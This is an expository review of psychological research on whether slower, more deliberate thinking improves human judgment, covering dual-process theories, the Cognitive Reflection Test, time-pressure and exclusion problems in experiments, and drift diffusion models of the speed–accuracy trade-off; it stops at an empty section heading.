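# Does Longer Deliberation Improve Human Judgment? The Evidence from Psychology

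## What deliberation is and why it is expected to help

Deliberation, also called reflection, is slow, effortful thinking that draws on working memory, the limited mental store in which a person holds information while using it. Psychologists contrast it with intuition, a judgment reached quickly and with little effort, without working through steps. The contrast goes back at least to antiquity, and theories of reasoning have relied on it since the 1960s. Much of the laboratory evidence that slower thinking is better comes from conflict problems, which are puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer.

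The most famous one is about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Nearly any adult can follow that arithmetic, yet the forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants got the answer right.

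The problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a three-item test that Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* to measure how able or disposed people are to reflect on a question and hold back the first response that comes to mind. Another item describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks how long the patch takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, though 24 is the number that springs to mind. Frederick found that CRT scores predict the choices people make in standard tests of decision theories. It is less clear what the scores measure, since a person needs some skill with numbers to do well. Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes that mathematical reflection tests correlated with moral decisions as a plain math test did, while reflection tests built on logic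 did not.

In a base-rate problem, a stereotype makes the wrong answer tempting. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of a person drawn at random from a sample of 995 men and 5 women. The person likes shopping, and the problem is to judge whether the person is a man or a woman. The description suggests a woman, but the group sizes (the base rates) favor a man by 199 to 1. Suppose that a liking for shopping were ten times as common among women as among men. By Bayes' rule, the odds would still favor a man by 199 to 10, or about a 95% chance. The odds would be even only if a liking for shopping were 199 times as common among women as among men.

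### The classic account

A dual-process account is any theory that explains judgment by the interplay of intuition and deliberation. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the version that most psychologists have in mind, called "default-interventionist". In this version, reading the problem automatically triggers a quick answer, the default. The person may then doubt it, but because thinking is tiring, most people settle for the answer they have. Those who feel doubt and have the motivation and mental capacity to act on it hold the default back and work out a replacement by deliberating. On this account, the people who say "10 cents" stopped at the default, while those who say "5 cents" had the same first thought and overrode it.

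According to Evans and Stanovich, the added effort should help because it supports hypothetical thinking. To check the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to suppose that it is true, keep that supposition separate from what they actually believe, and work out that the total would then be $1.20 rather than $1.10. This places a heavy load on working memory, and Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by that load and the capacity for supposition. Deliberation is often also slow, conscious and abstract, but these features are typical rather than defining. For example, most people seem to reach "10 cents" by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and Byrd reports that they are often aware of having done so, which means that a fast answer can also be a conscious one.

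Some of the best support for the account comes from syllogisms, in which participants judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich review, 71% of participants accepted as valid an invalid argument with a true conclusion: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. For valid arguments, the acceptance rate was 89% when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it was unbelievable. So both the logic and people's existing beliefs about the conclusion affected their judgments.

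Later experimenters hurried participants or gave them something to remember while they reasoned. Logical accuracy fell, and belief influenced answers more. If these conditions simply made the task harder, people would guess more, and random guessing would weaken the influence of both belief and logic. It seems more likely that the conditions disrupted a process that had been limiting the influence of belief.

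Deliberation is still not always reliable. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every right answer. Intuition does well when the available cues are useful and the person has had long practice with them. It does badly when such cues are missing or when someone has arranged them for profit, as designers of supermarket layouts do.

### Exclusivity and the switch

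De Neys identifies two assumptions in the classic account. One, which he calls exclusivity, is that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to a conflict problem, where a tempting wrong answer competes with it. It doesn't extend to problems like 2 + 2, which adults can answer intuitively. Theorists have made the same assumption outside logic. In one influential theory of moral judgment, people intuitively think that killing is wrong but have to deliberate to accept one death to prevent five.

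Evidence supported the exclusivity assumption, which holds that only deliberation leads to the right answer. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure often made that answer less common. If the assumption were true, the case for longer thought would be simple. But later experiments have cast serious doubt on it, because many people give the correct answer even when asked to respond immediately.

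The other assumption is that people have some way of switching from intuition to deliberation when they need it, but it is hard to explain how they do this. The traditional idea was that deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when the two disagree. De Neys objects that this is circular, because to notice that "10 cents" conflicts with the deliberate answer, a person would already need to have worked out the deliberate answer. Some theorists have proposed that both kinds of thinking always run in parallel. That removes the need for a switch, but it wastes effort on easy questions, and people would have to wait for the slow answer before they could tell whether it agreed with the quick one.

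His own solution gives up exclusivity. Both answers can come to mind intuitively, with different strengths, and it is a near tie between them that sets off deliberation. He writes the uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions on a scale from 0 to 1. Deliberation starts when U passes some threshold and ends when U drops below it. Take a person for whom "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2. Uncertainty is 0.3, which may be too little to prompt any checking, and the person answers wrongly with a faint sense that something is off. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 it is 0.9, and the person will probably stop and think.

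De Neys thinks the formula is too simple. Two weak intuitions of 0.1 each produce the same maximal uncertainty (U) as two strong ones of 0.9, although only the conflict between the strong pair seems worth resolving. Multiplying U by both strengths would fix that, giving 0.01 and 0.81, but this suggestion still needs testing. Even in the rough model, people deliberate for as long as the conflict lasts, so a long pause is partly a sign that the question was hard for that person. Studies that compare people who chose to answer slowly with people who chose to answer quickly therefore can't, by that comparison alone, show what extra time does.

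### Two processes or one?

Single-process theorists reject the idea that people switch between two kinds of thinking. They hold that intuition and deliberation differ only in degree, and that any line between them is arbitrary because effort and control vary continuously. They also point out that the features usually used to distinguish the two kinds do not reliably occur together. Six either-or features allow 64 combinations, but a strict two-system theory would permit only two. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023) conclude that the two systems "do not exist".

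Evans and Stanovich answer that no serious theory ever required all the features to occur together, and that a single all-or-nothing property is enough to separate two types of process. In their view, how carefully a person deliberates varies by degree. This answers the objection about the 64 combinations well enough. It is less convincing as a reply to the objection that the line is arbitrary, because dependence on working memory, the property they use to define the distinction, also seems to vary by degree.

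Recent experiments somewhat favor a single process. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) report an online experiment that instructed 128 participants to decide either intuitively or deliberately. Both kinds of decision could be explained by one model, in which pieces of information strengthen or weaken each other until they reach a stable state. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026), a study of 249 people, used tasks that required combining several pieces of information and had no built-in lure. People who scored as more reflective on the CRT decided more rationally but apparently used the same process as everyone else. These results show that one mechanism can be enough for such tasks, but not that it is enough for the bat-and-ball problem,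 which is built around a lure.

In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys (2021) argues that psychologists should drop the debate between the two kinds of model, because no good evidence settles it and settling it would not improve anyone's understanding of how thinking works. In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, Dewey says the debate is hard to settle partly because no amount of data can establish how large a difference in degree must be to count as a difference in kind. She would keep the question but reframe it as whether the mind recruits extra resources in one all-or-nothing step or gradually. Behavioral experiments may be unable to answer this, and she suspects it will require brain measurements.

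The question of whether longer thought improves judgment remains whichever side is right. Both sides agree that some judgments take more time and effort than others, and both have to explain what the extra effort is for.

### Four jobs for extra time

In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys (2025) argues that deliberation has four complementary functions: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation.

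Response control means holding an answer back. A person who thinks "10 cents" but doesn't say it is exercising control, even if they don't have a better answer yet. It is not clear how people do this. They may actively suppress the tempting answer or strengthen a competing one. De Neys also suggests that a strong intuition may fade by itself if the person doesn't act on it. In that case the person would only have to wait, and a delay could help even if they did very little reasoning during it.

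In response generation, deliberation produces a new answer. Most people have no intuition about what 220 × 30 equals, so they multiply 22 by 3 to get 66, then add two zeros to get 6,600, keeping each intermediate result in mind as they go. More time helps with such a problem only if the person knows the procedure.

Response justification is the search for reasons that support an answer. Beauvais (2024), in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, had participants solve bat-and-ball, base-rate and risky-choice problems with and without time pressure, and always gave them as long as they wanted to explain their answers. In two of the three tasks, people who reached the correct answer slowly were more likely to give a sound reason for it than people who reached it fast. This is a benefit, particularly when they have to convince someone else. But people can also look for reasons to support a wrong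 answer, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. De Neys stresses that people may use deliberation to defend the tempting answer, and that deliberating does not guarantee a correct one.

Regulation was added later. The 2023 paper discussed only the other three, though it allowed for "additional processes". It did raise a problem that would fit under regulation, that of how a person decides how hard to think and when to give up because something else is more pressing.

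People may spend extra time on any of these jobs or on a mixture of them, and measuring how long they take does not show which. If two people each spend five minutes on the same question, one may be checking an answer while the other looks for reasons to support an answer already chosen.

### What people expect of deliberation

People tend to think well of those who deliberate. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked 241 participants to rate six profiles of people who relied on either intuition or deliberation and who varied in accuracy. Participants rated deliberation higher than intuition, but they also took accuracy into account. Those who scored higher on the study's measures of individual differences gave lower ratings to intuition and to inaccurate deliberators, and higher ratings to accurate deliberators.

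The preference for deliberation also has limits. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *Deciding to be authentic*, found in five experiments that people favor intuition when authenticity matters. They propose that people see an intuitive choice as a truer expression of the self. In *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate than deliberate ones*, 401 members of the public said that they use intuition more often than deliberation when they form a first impression of a stranger, and that they prefer it and have more confidence in it. But intuition was no more accurate than deliberation in 21,739 judgments by users of a quiz app, who guessed people's characteristics from short videos.

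## How researchers measure decision quality and vary thinking time

The quiz-app guesses about strangers were easy to score because each question had a right answer. Many judgments, such as which job to take or which car to buy, have no correct answer to score against. Researchers must therefore choose a standard of decision quality before they can test whether longer thought improves these judgments, and the same choice can be good by one reasonable standard and poor by another.

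### Standards of decision quality

The simplest standard is whether an answer is factually correct. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, count the CRT's undisputed arithmetic as an advantage. The correct answers to other reasoning tasks are more disputed. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The textbook answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. Stupple and Ball (2023), in *Explaining normative–deliberative gaps is essential to dual-process theorizing*, point out that the most common choices make sense if judged by how much a person can expect to learn from each card. Participants may also understand a task differently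 from the experimenter, so a "wrong" answer does not always indicate hasty thinking.

Researchers can also check whether judgments are consistent with logic and probability, which doesn't require knowing the facts. Someone who thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller has made a mistake, whatever her job is. But consistent judgments can still be inaccurate.

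Researchers usually judge choices about gambles by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Intuition in Decision Making*, Hu, Leppänen and Franco (2025) offered 122 people a series of gambles with an even chance of winning or losing some number of points. A gamble that wins 60 points or loses 50 has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 5 points, so by this standard a person should accept it. But someone might refuse because losing 50 points would bother them more than winning 60 would please them, and it is hard to call that an error.

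When researchers can't check a judgment against the facts, they may compare it with experts' judgments. This method is only as reliable as the experts, and it penalizes anyone who notices something they missed. Researchers can also ask the same question twice and see whether the answer changes. Hu and colleagues presented each gamble twice, switching the sides of the screen on which the gain and the loss appeared. A person who accepted a gamble once and refused it the other time was probably careless or unsure. Stability alone is weak evidence of good judgment, though, because a person can make the same mistake both times.

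When the options differ in several features, researchers often ask how well a choice fits the person's own priorities. They compute a weighted sum for each option a:

V(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

Here xᵢ(a) is how good the option is on feature i, and wᵢ is how much the person says they care about that feature. The weights usually add up to 1, and the best option is the one with the highest V. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two cars and scores each feature as good (1) or bad (0):

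| Feature | Buyer's weight | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Fuel economy | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Comfortable seats | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trunk space | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound system | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Car A has more good features, three to two, but Car B scores higher by the buyer's own weights, 0.7 to 0.3. Car A is again the better choice by later satisfaction if, after a month of driving, she would rate it 8 out of 10 and Car B only 5, because Car B's seats hurt her back every day and she has had no accident in which its safety could matter.

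None of these standards is clearly the right one. Counting gives the sound system the same weight as safety. The buyer may have misjudged her own weights, as her sore back suggests. Her satisfaction after a month doesn't capture the value of safety in a crash that hasn't happened. It is also hard to use in practice because she will own only one of the cars, so researchers never see her ratings of both and have to compare groups of buyers. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which participants choose among several cars or apartments, and defining the best option is a problem there too.

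Satisfaction and regret can also depend on how a person decided, not only on what they chose. Stevenson and Hicks (2016), in *Trust your instincts*, describe earlier findings that people regret a decision less when they made it in their preferred style, even if it turns out to be wrong. Since many people think well of deliberation, some may be happier with a choice simply because they deliberated over it.

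### Ways of making people think more or less

Researchers cannot simply sort answers into intuitive and deliberate ones. As Dewey notes in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, this sorting relies on the exclusivity assumption, which holds that a given answer can come from only one of the two processes. De Neys rejects that assumption. Dewey recommends labeling answers only as more likely to come from intuition or from deliberation, and checking the labels. Researchers can instead change the conditions under which people answer, but every technique for doing so changes something besides the amount of thought.

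A deadline, often of 5 or 10 seconds, cuts deliberation short, but it also leaves less time to read the question and find the right button, which can cause mistakes unrelated to intuition. An enforced delay keeps people from answering for 10 or 20 seconds, but they may not spend that time thinking. A longer delay may also change their mood. In one bargaining game, a 15-minute wait made people less likely to reject offers, perhaps because their anger had faded.

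Researchers impose cognitive load by giving people a second task that occupies their working memory, such as remembering a pattern of dots, while letting them take as long as they like to answer. This task also divides their attention, and a participant determined to remember the dots correctly may neglect the question.

Instructions to rely on reason or on emotion are easy to give, but they show participants what the experimenter hopes to find. A participant told to follow their feelings may give the tempting answer while knowing it is wrong. Asking people for reasons slows them down, but it also makes them expect someone to read their reasons and may favor answers that are easy to defend in words. Paying for correct answers increases motivation, but it only works for questions that have a correct answer, which rules out most moral and political questions.

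Hu and colleagues complain that such techniques often fail to change how people think and give inconsistent results. The broadest comparison is a 2023 online experiment for which the researchers registered their hypotheses and main tests in advance. They randomly assigned 3,667 UK residents to 18 conditions: two control conditions, six meant to encourage intuition, eight to encourage deliberation, and two that asked for a fast answer and then a slower one. All participants answered five problems with tempting wrong answers, and three of the problems came from the CRT. The control participants got 2.24 right on average.

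The table below gives the results as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Technique | Change compared with the controls | d |
|---|---|---|
| Training that explained common biases | More correct answers | 0.58 |
| Shorter training without the explanations | More correct answers | 0.31 |
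| Giving reasons for each answer | More correct answers | 0.19 |
| Payment for correct answers | More correct answers | 0.18 |
| Enforced delay of 10 or 20 seconds | No clear improvement | |
| Instruction to rely on reason | No clear improvement | |
| Writing about a time when careful reasoning paid off | No clear improvement | |
| Cognitive load | More tempting wrong answers | up to 0.23 |
| 10-second deadline | More tempting wrong answers | 0.28 |
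| 5-second deadline | More tempting wrong answers | 0.35 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | More tempting wrong answers | 0.49 |

The deadlines worked even though participants met the 5-second limit only 30% of the time. But they also led to more wrong answers of other kinds, which suggests that part of their effect came from haste. Cognitive load and the emotion instruction did not increase these other errors.

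Participants who had to wait 20 seconds did better than those with a 5-second deadline (d = 0.48), but no better than those who took as long as they liked. Many experiments compare a hurried group with a delayed one and have no control group that sets its own pace. If the hurried group does worse in such an experiment, the result shows that people need some minimum of time, but not that they benefit from taking longer than they normally would.

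Even so, the experiment is not strong evidence that extra time is useless. Stupple and colleagues found that students with no time limit typically spent 19 to 35 seconds on a CRT item before giving either the tempting or the correct answer. A minimum wait of 10 or 20 seconds may therefore have added little to the time people would have taken anyway. With about 200 participants per condition, the researchers could also have missed a very small benefit.

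Researchers can't easily attribute the training's success to longer thought, because the training taught people about traps like the ones in the test. They also can't rely on participants' reports of how much they deliberated. Participants told to rely on reason said they had reasoned more, but they did not score higher.

### Slow answers and hard choices

Measuring how long people take to decide seems simpler than trying to change it, but response times alone don't show how people were thinking. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) showed that people also slow down when they like two options about equally, whatever kind of thinking they are doing. So if people who choose one option are slower than people who choose another, it doesn't follow that the slower group deliberated and the faster group followed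 intuition.

In one of Krajbich and colleagues' data sets, 25 participants made 70 choices between a division of money that was better for themselves and one that was better for someone else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1, which could suggest that selfishness is intuitive. But the more often a participant chose selfishly, the slower their generous choices were relative to their selfish ones, and for participants who chose each about equally often, the gap was close to zero. Once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred the chosen option, the difference disappeared. Selfish choices were faster overall because the experiment included more cases in which the selfish option was clearly more attractive.

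They then deliberately produced the pattern in a public goods game, in which each of four players decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The 175 participants each played three versions, which differed in how much every player received for each unit contributed. When the return was 0.3 units, the faster half of the participants contributed 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. When it was 0.9 units, the faster half contributed more, 70% against 58%. At 0.5 units, the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher who ran only the 0.9 version would have concluded that people are intuitively generous, and one who ran only the 0.3 version would have concluded that they are intuitively selfish.

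In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) also attribute slow responses in such games to conflict between the options. They found that people take longer to choose intermediate contributions than extreme ones. This fits De Neys's proposal that people keep thinking when two intuitions are nearly tied.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Commentary*, replied that the critique applies to fewer studies than it might seem. Many dual-process theorists don't label answers by their speed, and response times remain useful when the experimenter changes the problem itself. In base-rate problems, for example, people who give the stereotypical answer take about five seconds longer when the group sizes contradict the stereotype than when they support it. This slowdown shrinks when the group sizes are 700 and 300 instead of 995 and 5. But people who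 follow the group sizes take just as long in both cases. Pennycook and colleagues argue that this asymmetry is easier to explain if overriding a stereotype is a separate step. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, also found that people answered CRT questions faster when the researchers had rewritten them to make the tempting answer correct.

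These experiments make a good case that conflict slows people down, but that doesn't mean slower people get better answers. Among the 391 students that Stupple and colleagues tested, the correlation between total time and the number of correct CRT answers was only 0.18, so time accounted for about 3% of the variation in scores. On the bat-and-ball problem, correct answers took a median of 35 seconds, compared with 19 for the tempting wrong answer. On the lily-pad problem, correct answers and the tempting wrong answer took about the same time, at 28 and 25 seconds, while other wrong answers took 51. The slowest students on that problem apparently spent their time on unsuccessful calculations.

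### Dropping people who miss the deadline

Random assignment is meant to make the hurried and unhurried groups similar, but researchers can undo this by excluding people who miss the deadline. Suppose half of each group decides quickly and contributes $3 to a common pot, the other half decides slowly and contributes $1, and the deadline doesn't change what anyone contributes. If the slow deciders in the hurried group miss the deadline and researchers exclude them, that group's average contribution is $3. The unhurried group keeps all its members and averages $2. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the deadline made people more generous.

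Something like this probably happened in research on cooperation. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, coordinated 21 laboratories that repeated an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In the original, people contributed more to a common project when they had to decide within 10 seconds. In the replication, 65.9% of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline. The hurried group contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the delayed group when the researchers counted only people who had obeyed the time limits, but 0.37 points less when they counted everyone.

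Defenders of exclusion fairly object that including people who miss a deadline dilutes any real effect, because those people may have deliberated after all. But dilution doesn't explain these numbers well. If a 10-point effect existed for the third or so who complied and not for everyone else, the full comparison should still have shown a difference of about 3.5 points.

A better solution is to get more people to meet the time limit. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, let participants practice with the response slider and told them that they would earn nothing extra from the task if they missed the limit. About 90% then met it, and excluding the rest made little difference. With short instructions, hurried participants contributed 7.4 points more when counting everyone and 7.1 points more when counting only those who met the limit. The effect was statistically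 significant by one test, but the 95% confidence interval just included zero, and the effect disappeared with longer, more analytical instructions.

High compliance can also mean that the deadline was easy. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), participants who missed a 5-second limit had to repeat the trial, and 92% never missed it in the cooperation task. But participants with unlimited time took a median of 3.6 seconds to make the same decision, so the limit can't have hurried most people much.

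Other exclusions can unbalance the groups in the same way. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), extreme time pressure appeared to reduce cooperation, but the delayed group ended up with 127 more people than the hurried one, possibly because people who failed comprehension questions were excluded. The researchers calculated that the missing people would have had to give away about 60% of their money, on average, to make the result nonsignificant. They thought this unlikely because average cooperation in the study was well below 50%.

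### Reflective people and longer thinking

People with a reflective style do somewhat better on several measures. Alaybek, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The relations of reflective and intuitive thinking styles with task performance*, combined studies of job performance. Performance correlated at 0.213 with a reflective style and 0.051 with an intuitive one, and reflective style still predicted performance after they accounted for intelligence and conscientiousness. Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, combined 145 samples and found that more reflective people were somewhat less likely to believe in conspiracy theories (a correlation of −0.189).

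Such correlations compare different people, who may also differ in education, knowledge and skill with numbers, so they don't show what would happen if one person thought for longer. Alaybek and colleagues also found that the link between reflective style and job performance was stronger in work with more time pressure. This suggests that time isn't the main explanation, because if reflective people did better mainly by taking longer, their advantage should shrink when time is short.

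In a gambling experiment by Hu and colleagues, people with high CRT scores made better choices by the standard of expected value, but they seemed to rely more on intuition than low scorers did. The researchers estimated this using a drift diffusion model, which assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, here "accept" or "reject". Someone with no initial leaning starts halfway between the boundaries, and Hu and colleagues treated a starting point closer to one of them as a sign of intuition. That interpretation is debatable, since other researchers have used the starting point to represent prior beliefs or learned associations. Skill with numbers may also explain why high scorers do well. In some studies, CRT scores did not help predict decisions once researchers accounted for numerical skill, and a person who is good with numbers may judge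 a gamble well without thinking longer.

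## Gathering more evidence: the trade-off between speed and accuracy

People can improve a judgment by taking in more information before making it. Researchers can use the drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds, to calculate how much the extra time improves accuracy.

In a common laboratory task, some dots on a screen move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and participants judge the shared direction. At any moment, the random movement can hide that direction or make the dots seem to be moving the opposite way. When participants watch for longer, the random movements tend to cancel out while the shared movement adds up.

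Suppose a person keeps a running total that starts at 0, goes up when a glimpse favors the right answer and goes down when it favors the wrong one. The person gives the right answer if the total reaches +a and the wrong answer if it reaches −a. The bound, a, is the amount of evidence the person demands, so a cautious person has a high bound. The drift, v, is how fast the total rises on average, and the noise, s, is the size of its random ups and downs. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give two formulas for this case:

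accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so when the bound is high, the mean time is close to a/v, the distance divided by the speed.

Let v and s both equal 1, in arbitrary units. A person with a bound of 0.5 is right 73% of the time and takes 0.23 units of time on average. A bound of 1 gives 88% accuracy in 0.76 units, and a bound of 2 gives 98% in 1.93 units. Raising the bound from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points for about half a unit of time, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 10 points and takes more than twice as much extra time. Going from 2 to 3 would add less than 2 points and take about one more unit.

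Psychologists have good reasons to take the model seriously. It reproduces the typical pattern of response times, with many fairly quick answers and a long tail of slow ones. In monkeys watching moving dots, the activity of certain neurons builds up while the animal decides, and the moment it reaches a fixed level predicts when the animal responds. Also, when the evidence is equally good from one question to the next, no other stopping rule matches the accuracy of the model's rule in less time on average.

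### How much evidence is enough

A person with many questions to answer may care less about each answer than about the number of correct answers per hour. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) calls this the reward rate and defines it as accuracy divided by the sum of the decision time and the delay before the next question. The reward rate usually rises and then falls as the bound (the amount of evidence required before answering) goes up.

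With the numbers above and a delay of 5 units before the next question, bounds of 0.5, 1 and 2 give 0.140, 0.153 and 0.142 correct answers per unit of time, so the middle bound is best. With a delay of 1 unit, they give 0.59, 0.50 and 0.34, so the hastiest person does best, because deliberation makes up more of the total time per question when the delay is short.

In that calculation, a wrong answer only forfeits a reward. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for mistakes in a game that shows the running total of evidence on the screen. A pigeon wanders between two piles of seeds, and the player bets on which pile it is heading for. Each round allowed 600 pigeon steps, so waiting longer meant placing fewer bets. When mistakes carried no penalty, quick guessing was the best strategy.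 When a correct bet earned one coin and a mistake lost four, quick guessing was the worst strategy, and earnings rose steeply with the bound before leveling off. The 60 players correctly raised their bounds when mistakes were penalized.

In the round with the four-coin penalty, players who waited longer were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77. That is far stronger than the correlation of 0.18 that Stupple and colleagues found between total time and CRT scores. One likely reason is that every player got new evidence of the same quality with each step the pigeon took, while a student solving the bat-and-ball problem has all the information from the start.

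People don't adjust perfectly, though. Another 60 people played a version of the game in which easy and hard bets came in an unpredictable order. They would have earned more by waiting for more evidence on the easy bets, where each step was more informative, but they used about the same bound for both. *Of monkeys and men* reviews studies in which people set bounds close to the one that maximizes reward rate, though some, especially those new to the task, waited for more evidence than was worth their time.

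Advice to "take your time" may change the drift as well as raise the bound. In *Autistic and non-autistic children’s perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, children told to be accurate raised their bounds, and their drift stayed the same. But *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* describes other experiments in which instructions about speed and accuracy also changed the estimated drift. If hurrying lowers the drift, hurried people get poorer evidence as well as less of it, and formulas with a fixed v underestimate how much accuracy they lose.

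### A bad start or misleading evidence

So far the running total has started at 0. Suppose instead that it starts at z = −0.4, because the wrong answer seems right before the person has considered any evidence. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give a formula for this case. With v and s equal to 1, it becomes

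error rate = (exp(−2z) − exp(−2a)) / (exp(2a) − exp(−2a))

With a bound of 0.5, the wrong answer is only 0.1 away and the right one 0.9 away, and the person is right about 21% of the time. With a bound of 2, accuracy rises to 96%, because the wrong answer's head start is still 0.4 but matters much less when both answers are farther away. Raising the bound greatly reduces this kind of error, but the average decision takes about twenty times as long, 2.24 time units instead of 0.11.

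Caution lowers accuracy when the evidence favors the wrong answer. The drift is then negative, so a higher bound makes the total more likely to reach the bound for the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in each case, with a drift of −1 for the misleading evidence.

| Bound | Neutral start, good evidence | Start at −0.4, good evidence | Neutral start, misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 21% | 27% |
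| 1 | 88% | 71% | 12% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 2% |

When the bound is low, a bad starting point and misleading evidence lead to similar accuracy. Suppose hurried answers were right 21% of the time in one group and 27% in the other. A researcher who saw only those answers would have little reason to expect that more time would greatly improve the first group's accuracy and make the second group's much worse.

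In the base-rate problem about the person who likes shopping, more time could help or hurt. If the stereotype only biases people toward "woman" at the start, those who go on to weigh the group sizes will probably correct their answer. If they keep searching the description for hints, each one may suggest a woman again, and more time will only strengthen the mistake.

Most sets of questions probably contain some of each kind. Suppose the evidence favors the right answer on 80% of questions and the wrong one on the other 20%, is equally strong in both cases, and the person starts out neutral. Accuracy is then 64%, 73% and 79% at the three bounds, and it can't exceed 80% however long the person thinks.

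Response times offer a partial clue to why people make errors. In the simplest version of the model, right and wrong answers take equally long on average. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that errors are faster than correct answers if the starting point varies from question to question, because most errors then happen when the total starts close to the wrong bound. If the drift varies instead, errors are slower than correct answers. Bogacz and colleagues explain that most errors then come from questions with weak evidence, which take longer to answer. Fast errors are therefore a hint that more caution would help. Consistently misleading evidence doesn't produce this difference in response times, because with a neutral start wrong answers take as long as right ones.

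### Intuition as a starting point

Some researchers equate a person's intuition with the starting point. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) tested this idea with 102 people who each made 200 choices between two divisions of money. For example, they could take 95 and leave another person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. Participants had to answer within 2 seconds in one block, had to wait 10 seconds in another, and had no time limit in the rest.

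If everyone started from the midpoint, the lower bounds under time pressure would push each person toward an even mix of generous and selfish choices. Instead, generous people became more generous under time pressure and selfish people more selfish. A starting point near each person's usual choice explains this well. The enforced wait made selfish people less selfish, but its effect on generous people was not statistically significant. These results may help explain why experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people more generous, since the average effect depends on who takes part. A biased start need not be a mistake, because there is no correct division of the money and someone who nearly always chooses the same way saves time by starting close to that choice.

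Hu and colleagues also used the starting point as their measure of intuition. Over 200 gambles per person, people with higher CRT scores relied more on intuition only when the possible loss was larger than the possible gain. The correlation was about 0.28 in those gambles and close to zero in gambles with a larger gain. High scorers clearly made better choices only in the gambles with a larger loss, and they did not take longer to choose in those gambles.

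This is evidence against the view that high scorers do well because they hold back their intuitions, but it is weaker evidence that their intuitions made them better gamblers. In one version of the model, the starting point accounted for about three quarters of the link between CRT scores and better choices, but in the versions that best fit each person's data, it accounted for about 22%, which was not statistically significant.

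The starting point may also be a flawed measure of intuition. The gambles came in random order, so participants could not know whether the gain or the loss would be larger until the numbers appeared. Yet Hu and colleagues estimated a separate starting point for each type of gamble. They assume that people compare the two amounts intuitively at the outset, which is plausible with numbers like 60 and 50. If so, part of what they call intuition is a quick and accurate reading of the evidence rather than a leaning people had before they saw it.

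Hu and colleagues also analyzed data from 36 people who had each made 200 choices between gambles and 200 choices about sharing money. People who relied more on intuition in one task did not reliably do so in the other. The sample was small, but the result gives little support to the idea that some people tend to decide intuitively whatever the task.

### Evidence that changes during the decision

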